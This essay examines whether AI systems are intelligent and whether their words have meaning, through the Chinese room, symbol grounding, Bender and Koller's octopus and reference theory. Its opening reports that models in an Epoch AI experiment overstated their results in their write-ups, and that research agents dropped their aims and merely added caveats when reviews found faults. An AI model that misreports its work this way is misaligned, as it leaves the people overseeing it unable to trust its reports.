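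Models fail most clearly at finding a new direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

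AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar experiment. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a large budget of $3,000, then asked the original authors to review the papers the agents wrote. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of the budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on in the same direction. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their preferences are unlikely to explain the unspent money.

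These failures count against the claim that AI matches people across all intellectual work. They don't suggest that the agents failed for lack of a body, because a human researcher would have done the same work at a computer. The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to abandon them. Experience of the physical world might help with that, but none of these experiments tested it. The human lead in ideas also seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that, for the version released in November, one researcher credited the company's coding agent with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after the agent suggested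 a change.

### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test without being intelligent. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour-long test, so programmers could in principle list and store every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Because the machine only looks up its replies, Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

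The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same objection to Chen and colleagues in the comments at Daily Nous. People often reply that the table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because if an unintelligent system *could* produce the right behaviour, intelligence cannot simply consist in producing it. He is right, but Chen and colleagues only need behaviour to be good evidence of intelligence, just as a footprint is good evidence that someone has walked past even though a person could carve one.

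The size of a table of stored replies matters when we ask whether good answers are evidence of intelligence. Suppose the interrogator types 100 words, and only ten words would make sense at each point. The machine then needs a stored reply for each of 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if each of the 15 trillion or so tokens in Llama 3.1 405B's training text were the start of a separate stored conversation, they would cover about one in 10^87 of the possible conversations. A model that keeps giving sensible answers must be working most of them out in some way.

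The table also has trouble with new problems, because it gives the right answer only if someone put it there. Before October 2026 nobody could have entered a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody had one. Block's imaginary list might include one, but only if his programmers could tell a correct proof from a plausible mistake, and then they would have done the mathematics themselves. The engineers who built the Claude model had not done that mathematics, so we can't say that its proof merely displays their intelligence, as we can say of the table's answers and its programmers.

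This rules out a table of finished answers, but a system might still solve a "new" problem by finding an old answer or slightly changing one. This has happened. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI staff announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found them in the published literature, where the keeper of the list of problems had missed them. A paper from early 2026, quoted by a commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), warned that even the apparently original AI solutions to such problems were so simple that people had probably found them before without publishing them. The physics results probably depend partly on memory too, since the agents did nearly as well without the web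 on problems that rely on published formulas.

Some of those commenters argued that language models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. One wrote that there was no reason to expect original proofs. That prediction has proved wrong, and the distinction was doubtful anyway. Another commenter pointed out that when data have very many dimensions, as text does, almost every new input lies outside the region the examples cover, so nearly everything a model does with new text counts as extrapolation. The same commenter mentioned research on the inner workings of models that is hard to explain as simple gap-filling. For example, researchers have found "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. These work even on made-up sequences, so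 the model has learned a general procedure for using patterns it has never seen.

A system could also find new answers by trying a huge number of things. Anthropic describes how a research version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After a staff member who was not a mathematician told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks. Blind search would still have failed. If a proof has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^100 candidates, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so most of the achievement lies in choosing what to try. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on a problem that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved.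 In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, he called the result a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving".

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Even if a system doesn't look up stored answers, it could use many other processes, and some of these may be so unlike human thought that not everyone would call them intelligent.

### How a system was made

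Maudlin's other argument is about evidence, so it does not depend on the size of the table. He says that a quick look in a grocery shop is enough to tell that something is real fruit, but it would not be enough if you learned that many people had been making imitation fruit and that you might be looking at some. Similarly, other people's behaviour is better evidence of intelligence than the same behaviour from a machine, because we know that people have brains like ours and that engineers did not build them to produce convincing sentences. Treating the two differently takes all the available information into account, so it is not a bias.

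This is a good objection to the second step of Chen and colleagues' argument. Suppose a pupil who understands a subject has a 95% chance of passing an exam, and so does a pupil who has only memorised last year's answers, if the questions are the same. A pass is then no evidence that the pupil understands the subject. If the questions are new and the second pupil's chance falls to 5%, a pass favours understanding by 19 to 1. A fluent essay from a language model is a bit like a pass on the old questions, since the model has trained on a vast number of fluent essays.

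Maudlin's principle therefore supports the case for machine intelligence in some instances. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was not in any training text, so knowing how the model produced it makes it better evidence of intelligence. Maudlin himself says that no output is enough by itself to show intelligence. One can agree with him and still think that an output is enough when combined with knowledge of how it was produced.

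The same point applies to the alien on the radio. Maudlin would credit an alien, even a silicon-based one, with intelligence more readily than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. If our confidence in the alien's intelligence rests on that assumption, the example gives little support for intelligence in machines. To make their case, Chen and colleagues would need an alien whose origins were unknown to us, or one that had learned to talk by studying our broadcasts.

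In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no alternative explanation for human cognitive behaviour, whereas it is already a sufficient explanation of what language models do that they are statistical systems optimised to predict tokens. In his view, to show that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

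No machine could meet Vannacci's standard, because everything a computer does can be fully explained by its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of cells and chemicals, the standard would also seem to imply that people had never been intelligent. And "it predicts tokens" explains much less than he suggests, because it describes what the training rewards but not the procedures the model learned in order to predict well. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

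### Which objections the new results answer

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues with both factual claims and arguments of principle. Several of the factual claims are less convincing now. For example, they discounted AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions recombined existing techniques and because some of these problems are obscure rather than deep. That was reasonable at the time, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was not obscure. Hundreds of papers relied on it, and leading researchers had spent years trying to refute it. The new proof may well combine existing techniques too, but most human proofs also do this.

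They also wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. This is no longer true of well-defined tasks with checkable answers, although the failed research papers show that it still holds for more open-ended work. They complained that developers train systems on benchmarks, or on data that closely resemble them. That is still a fair criticism of many tests, but it doesn't apply to a problem that nobody had solved. Their evidence that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs came from studies published in 2023, well before the current systems.

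Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that AI depends on people to set its tasks and to evaluate and correct its work. This is now half true. Lean can check a proof without a mathematician's help, and agents correct many of their own errors. But people still usually choose the problem, and a person told Claude to try again after 650 failures. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Even if the forecast is right, it is weak evidence about intelligence, because economic effects also depend on how quickly firms adopt a technology and what they use it for.

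A proof can't answer some other objections. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when there was little evidence, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Someone who looked only at the cases where they agreed would trust the models too much in the others. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that later models have a related weakness.

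Quattrociocchi and colleagues' position is in some tension with a definition they cite, though. They accuse others of weakening the original meaning of artificial general intelligence, and they give Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of that original meaning. The definition counts only the rewards an agent collects, whatever goes on inside it. Someone who accepts it can object that we haven't tested the models in enough environments, or that they fail in too many, but not that good performance across all of them would come from the wrong kind of process.

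Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that current models have no persistent goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree but deny that this matters, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Solving harder problems won't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept the same results. It also won't show whether a system understands its own words, because the proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof about switches whether or not the system that wrote it knows what a switch is.

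## The argument that words mean nothing to a system without senses

Someone can accept everything that AI systems have achieved and still say that the systems' words mean nothing to them. Three common arguments for this view are the Chinese room, the symbol grounding problem and the octopus test. People often cite them together, although they are different objections. Giving a system senses would address the symbol grounding problem but would make no difference to the Chinese room argument.

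### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no. The answer isn't in the story, but the programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

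The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules tell him only which shapes to hand back when certain other shapes come in. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also gets questions in English, which he understands and answers equally well.

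The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion. Searle also needs a third premise, which he defends when he replies to his critics:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, any system that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by hand and still understand no Chinese.
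3. If Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The first two premises would be enough if Searle himself were the system that runs the program. According to the "systems reply", he is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

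Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain Chinese word refers to hamburgers. He adds that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. We can describe digestion as information processing, so if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

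The answer about memorising is weaker than it looks. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that a man who had memorised the rules would be running an interpreter, as computers do all the time. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, and what is true of one program need not be true of the other. The philosopher David Cole, in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines asking the room questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle, who has no idea what he is saying. If running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind isn't Searle's, so his ignorance is not evidence against it. In the same way, a brain can understand English even though no single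 neuron does.

None of this shows that anything in the room understands. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person following rules could produce a separate understanding without being aware of it. But Searle's argument depends on the third premise, which he supports mainly by saying that the alternative is absurd.

That sense of absurdity may come partly from the scale of the example. Suppose Searle worked through Llama 3.1 405B by hand, doing one multiplication for each of its 405 billion parameters. At one multiplication per second, he would need almost 13,000 years to produce a single token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the room's slowness because he thinks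 speed is essential to intelligence. Maudlin disagrees and concludes that slowness does not rule out thinking. He is probably right, since a very slow speaker of Chinese still understands Chinese. But our intuitions about a man with a rulebook are poor evidence about a process far too large for us to picture.

The "robot reply" is that a computer controlling a robot with a camera, arms and legs could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He has gained only more symbols, so by this reasoning a body would not help at all.

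Searle thinks that even a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. He compares it to a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes. He thinks a machine could understand only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, though it might be made of different stuff, and he allows that Martians may have minds. His argument is therefore against the claim that a system can understand *just because* it runs a program. A robot whose mind was only a program would not understand, for the same reason that a chatbot would not, while a living brain in a vat might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a textbook that concludes from Searle's argument that meaning requires embodied experience, but this is the robot reply, which Searle rejected.

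The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle rejected the robot reply too quickly. Fodor agreed that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot's head provides the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every kind of link is wrong. Fodor seems right, because Searle shows at most that someone could do the robot's computing without knowing what the symbols stand for, but the question was whether the robot would know.

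The argument also depends on what "understand" means. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all, and he says computers understand nothing. If understanding Chinese meant being able to answer questions in it, the room would understand by definition. So the word has to mean something that perfect answers don't guarantee and that Searle would notice if he had it. In later work he tied understanding to consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this step. The argument is most persuasive as a claim about conscious understanding, because Searle knows from his own experience that he doesn't follow the Chinese.

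Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Good answers alone can't do that, because Searle already assumed perfect answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry, that if a system used language as well as people do in every context, no test could detect that it lacked understanding, and the notion of understanding would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. That is a good reason to ignore whether a system understands when choosing a translator, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

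### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) accepted Searle's argument and asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it. Harnad thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer, whereas the meanings in our heads don't depend on anyone else's interpretation.

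Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. An adult who tried to learn Chinese from it would look up one string of unknown characters and find another, without end. The adult might still succeed, because people have deciphered ancient languages, but the decipherers relied on a language they already knew and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks that no one could learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and that having all of Chinese literature would not help.

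1. A learner who has only symbols can explain a symbol only by means of other symbols.
2. If none of the symbols means anything to the learner, explaining some by others will never give any of them a meaning.
3. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something other than symbols.
4. Only the ability to sort things by means of the senses can provide this.
5. Therefore, a system without senses has no meanings of its own.

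Harnad's remedy starts with telling things apart. When we look at horses, we form internal copies of the shapes they cast on our retinas, and we can compare these copies to judge how alike two horses are. Recognising something as a horse also requires picking out the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, because horses look different from every angle and some look rather like mules. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback on whether it had given the right name. A causal chain running through the senses would then connect the name "horse" to horses.

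Once "horse" and "stripes" are tied directly to things in the world, a definition can connect "zebra" to the world through them. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but has been told it is a horse with stripes, can recognise one at first sight. In a recent post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad reports that as few as 1,000 words might need a direct tie, and that these are among the words children learn earliest. Definitions could supply the meanings of all the others.

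This explains how a language model could teach someone a word that means nothing to the model. The learner must already know what the words in the explanation refer to, but its source doesn't have to. A printed dictionary works the same way.

The second premise most directly concerns language models. It is convincing for a single definition, but less obviously true of trillions of words whose patterns of use reflect the things people were writing about. In his remark about Chinese literature, Harnad asserts that quantity makes no difference, but he does not prove it. Some theories of reference imply that he is wrong.

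Harnad's original definition of the problem doesn't quite fit current systems either, because it concerned programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He held that neural networks were not such systems, and he listed their freedom from the grounding problem as an advantage. Language models are neural networks, so Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for vectors. Using vectors instead of symbols doesn't help a text-only model much, though, because the model receives only the token "horse" and the tokens around it, while the network in Harnad's remedy received something with the shape of a horse.

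The fourth premise is the only one that mentions the senses. In 1990 Harnad presented his remedy as one possible solution, but in the recent post he says that grounding can only come from sensing and acting. Software agents are a possible counterexample. An agent can create a file, rename it, delete it and then find that it is gone. Its word "file" is linked to something it can act on and get wrong, although it neither sees nor touches anything. Harnad could reply that the agent only receives more symbols. But a file is made of symbols, so in this case the symbols are what the word refers to. The same answer doesn't work for the word "horse", because horses aren't made of symbols.

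It is also unclear whether the argument requires a body or only senses. The 1990 paper concentrates on vision, though Harnad says in a footnote that motor skills are no doubt just as important. A multimodal model that learns from captioned photographs which features go with the word "horse" comes fairly close to what that paper describes. The recent post also requires the system to learn by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of object. By this standard, a model that has only seen pictures of horses has no grounded word for them.

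Harnad's tests reflect the same demand. He calls Turing's typed conversation T2. In T3, a robot must also be able to do what a person can with the things its words refer to, such as recognise, sort and handle them. He thinks our verbal abilities, which he compares to a pen pal's, rest on these physical ones. He places language models at T2 and says they reach it by cheating, because they exploit an enormous amount of text by people whose own words are grounded. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and everyone else.

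"Cheating" is a fair description if the aim is to explain how people come to use language, since no child reads trillions of words. It is a weaker criticism of the machine. Harnad said in 1990 that the grounding problem matters for models of the human mind and not for AI in general, and that a program that performs well doesn't need intrinsic meaning, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

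Harnad and Searle disagree about whether the Chinese room argument applies to a robot with sensors. Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, argues that it doesn't apply to systems that do more than manipulate symbols. Turning light into a signal is a physical process, and a man following rules for symbols isn't carrying it out. Searle in the robot's head is therefore not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to understand Chinese is weaker evidence about the robot than he thought.

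Harnad concedes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that passing T3 would still not prove that the robot had a mind. Hauser (1993) objects in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that this undermines the case for the harder test, because if behaviour is no evidence of thought, adding more kinds of behaviour won't help. The objection is serious if T3 is meant to detect consciousness. But grounding, as Harnad describes it, doesn't require feeling. In his sense, a word means something to a system only if the system can pick out and deal with what the word refers to, and a test of behaviour can measure that.

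### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) aimed their argument directly at language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

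The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" in similar exchanges, so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

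The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller define the meaning relation of a language as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. The pair ("Open the window!", the wish that the listener open a certain window) belongs to M. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Their claim is then:

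1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore, a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

They go on to predict how such a system will behave:

5. People constantly talk about new things, and only a system that has learned meaning can keep responding sensibly.
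6. Therefore, a system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also reads Bender and Koller as saying that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus. Searle made no such prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave it out of their version of the story, in which the humans may never notice the switch and the octopus's words still have no meaning of their own.

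The argument concerns a system's lack of contact with what words refer to, not its lack of a body. The octopus has eyes and eight arms and can learn a great deal about the sea, but it has no contact with the things A and B talk about, so it can't check its guesses about what they mean. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the listener understood, neither of which would require a body.

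They also stress that listeners attribute intentions to a sender who may not have them. That is a separate problem from not knowing what words mean. Someone who reads a sentence aloud to test a microphone isn't trying to tell anybody anything but still knows what the sentence means.

How much the argument shows depends on how it defines meaning and understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that systems dealing only with form lack understanding because of how Bender and Koller define it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it refers to, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, the octopus has none, but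 if it includes sense, a language model's representations may carry some meaning.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it. Bender and Koller support this premise with an example from programming. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on the running of a program, could not execute one because it would have no way to learn what that involves. Some colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

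That condition seems unnecessary. A model that correctly predicts the expected output is already learning something about what the program does, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. The same applies to arithmetic, because both a sum and its answer can appear in text, but not to coconuts, which can't themselves appear in text. So the third premise is much more plausible for words about physical things than for words about programs or numbers.

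Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them but not from television, and toddlers learned a new word better when they and the speaker were attending to the same thing. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner could get from vastly more text.

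### What became of the prediction

In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist offers advice, and published the first five results. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once produced no number. They argued that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

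The claim about arithmetic failed within months. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020 and trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing some worked examples in its prompt. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) suggested that a text-only octopus might well say something creative about the sticks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT in 2024 readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger".

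Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears and catapults. This is now weak evidence, because Bender and Koller's paper and many discussions of it are on the internet, where developers collect training text. Unpublished problems, such as the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra mostly got right even without the web, are a better test. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep giving sensible ones. They overlooked that it might learn general procedures instead.

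One defence of the prediction is that chatbots have learned from people's ratings, and often from images, as well as from text. Bender and Koller had said that their argument did not cover systems with other sources of information, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warned that the argument supports no strong prediction about models trained mainly, but not only, to predict text. This defence is reasonable for today's chatbots, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3's arithmetic, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text.

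Another possible defence is that the tests turned out not to require understanding. Bender and Koller considered this defence for machine translation. If models trained without paired translations came to translate as well as models trained with them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation might then not require understanding. Someone could likewise argue that answering questions about bears doesn't require it. The claim about meaning could then still be true, but GPT-2's bad answers would not be evidence for it, even though Bender and Koller attributed those answers to the model not knowing what the words meant.

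Part of the prediction still holds for text-only models. Bender and Koller said the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects in front of it, and *The Singleton Fallacy*, which is otherwise critical of them, agrees that a text-only model could not recognise a bear. A multimodal model can recognise objects in photographs, but it has learned from text paired with images, the kind of data Bender and Koller said was necessary.

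*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that even here text supplies more than one might expect. It reports that a simple linear transformation maps word vectors from a language model closely onto image vectors from a separate vision model. The positions of words relative to one another therefore resemble those of the corresponding pictures. How far this answers the octopus argument depends on how researchers find the transformation. If they need examples of matching words and pictures, those examples supply the link that the octopus never had. If they could find it from the two patterns alone, a learner with enough text and unlabelled photographs might work out which photographs show a bear.

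## How a system trained on text could refer to the world

People who say that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great are talking about Aristotle, even though they never met him. Their use of the name goes back, through teachers and books, to people who knew him. If a person can refer to something through a chain of other speakers, perhaps a language model can too.

### Reference through a community

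Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two copies of one sentence. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's message.

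Suppose Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits Peano with something Gödel did, and Luke repeats the claim in a message. If beliefs determined what a name refers to, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. The message is plainly false, so something else must connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's history provides the connection. Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano.

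Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet they are talking about different liquids. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have still said something false, because the word refers to whatever tree the experts call a beech.

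Bender and Koller's octopus argument assumed that a text-only system receives only the form of language. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in training text have histories, and that these histories fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. In their example, Luke learns the name "Peano" from a sentence. His word refers to Peano even though he has no access to the name's history and would probably get it wrong if asked. So if a model learns the name from the same sentence, its word also refers to Peano, provided that the model belongs to the community that uses the name.

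Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether language models belong to our linguistic community. Chatbots talk with people in ordinary ways, which is a reason to think they do. If members must also be able to draw the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, language models can probably do so, because inferences connect words with other words, and that is what these models are best at.

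Intentions are a harder problem. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that most expressions could mean several things, and that only a speaker's intentions settle which one is meant. Mandelkern and Linzen answer one version of this objection. If referring to Peano required intending to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke would fail, because he intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness. But reference might require a much weaker intention, such as to use the name as other people do, which Luke clearly has. Whether a language model intends anything is as controversial as whether its words refer.

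The community reply also leaves Harnad's question mostly open. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a word that refers to Peano, but nobody concludes that the photocopier means anything by it. Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately ask only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself does. The comparison with a photocopier isn't quite fair, since, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models mostly write sentences that no human has written. But Harnad wanted to know how words could mean something to the system that produces them, and the history of other people's use of a word doesn't explain that.

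### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus argument assumes. They think a concept gets much of its meaning from its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues mention "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as concepts that don't come directly from perception. Someone who knows that a prime number has exactly two divisors, that 7 is prime and that 9 isn't, understands the term without having seen or touched a prime number, and text is full of relations like these.

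Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has captured these relations. They say that knowing its architecture, its training data or the task it learned is not enough. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Pavlick (2023) similarly holds that questions about grounding call for experiments on those states rather than thought experiments alone.

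But conceptual roles don't fix what a word refers to. On Earth and Twin Earth, "water" has the same role in people's thinking but refers to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they separate meaning from reference, but that leaves the connection between "coconut" and coconuts largely unexplained. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a conceptual role may be all there is to the meaning of a word like "and". If so, a model that has learned from text how "and" works in reasoning would be missing none of its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this is true of more than a very small group of words, though mathematical terms would arguably add many more.

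Reto Gubelmann, who takes meaning to be entirely a matter of how people use words, denied in 2024 that the grounding problem applies to language models at all. His view removes the problem for "coconut" as well as for "and", but it doesn't explain how anyone's use of "coconut" comes to be about a particular kind of fruit. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the language technology researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

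### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (posted in 2023, final version published in February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most detailed case that language models can refer to things. They begin by separating five meanings of "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, with the city |
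| Sensorimotor | The representation of a word with representations of sights, sounds and movements | "Football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation with another's | Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | Words with a store of facts | MYCIN, an early medical program, looking up symptoms in its rules about blood infections |

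They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how either connects to the world. They object to Harnad's remedy for the same reason, since tying the word "horse" to a mental image of a horse helps only if something ties the image to horses.

This is a little unfair to Harnad. In *Vector Grounding? (2023)*, a reply to the first version, he writes that grounding was always about the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves. His original proposal also included a causal chain from the horse, through the senses, to the name. Both sides therefore want referential grounding but disagree about what it requires.

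### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions from teleosemantics, a group of theories that try to explain how a state of a brain can be about something. An internal state refers to a feature of the world if it meets two conditions:

- **Information:** the state carries information about that feature because of some causal connection between them, and the system uses the information.
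- **Selection:** evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information, so carrying it is the state's function.

Every effect carries some information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information, and nobody thinks the rings mean anything. So to refer to the world, a system must use the information it carries.

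The selection condition allows for mistakes. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. In the same way, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Some optical illusions make them fire where there is no edge, and we can say they have misrepresented the scene. Without this function, we could say only that their firing was imperfectly correlated with edges.

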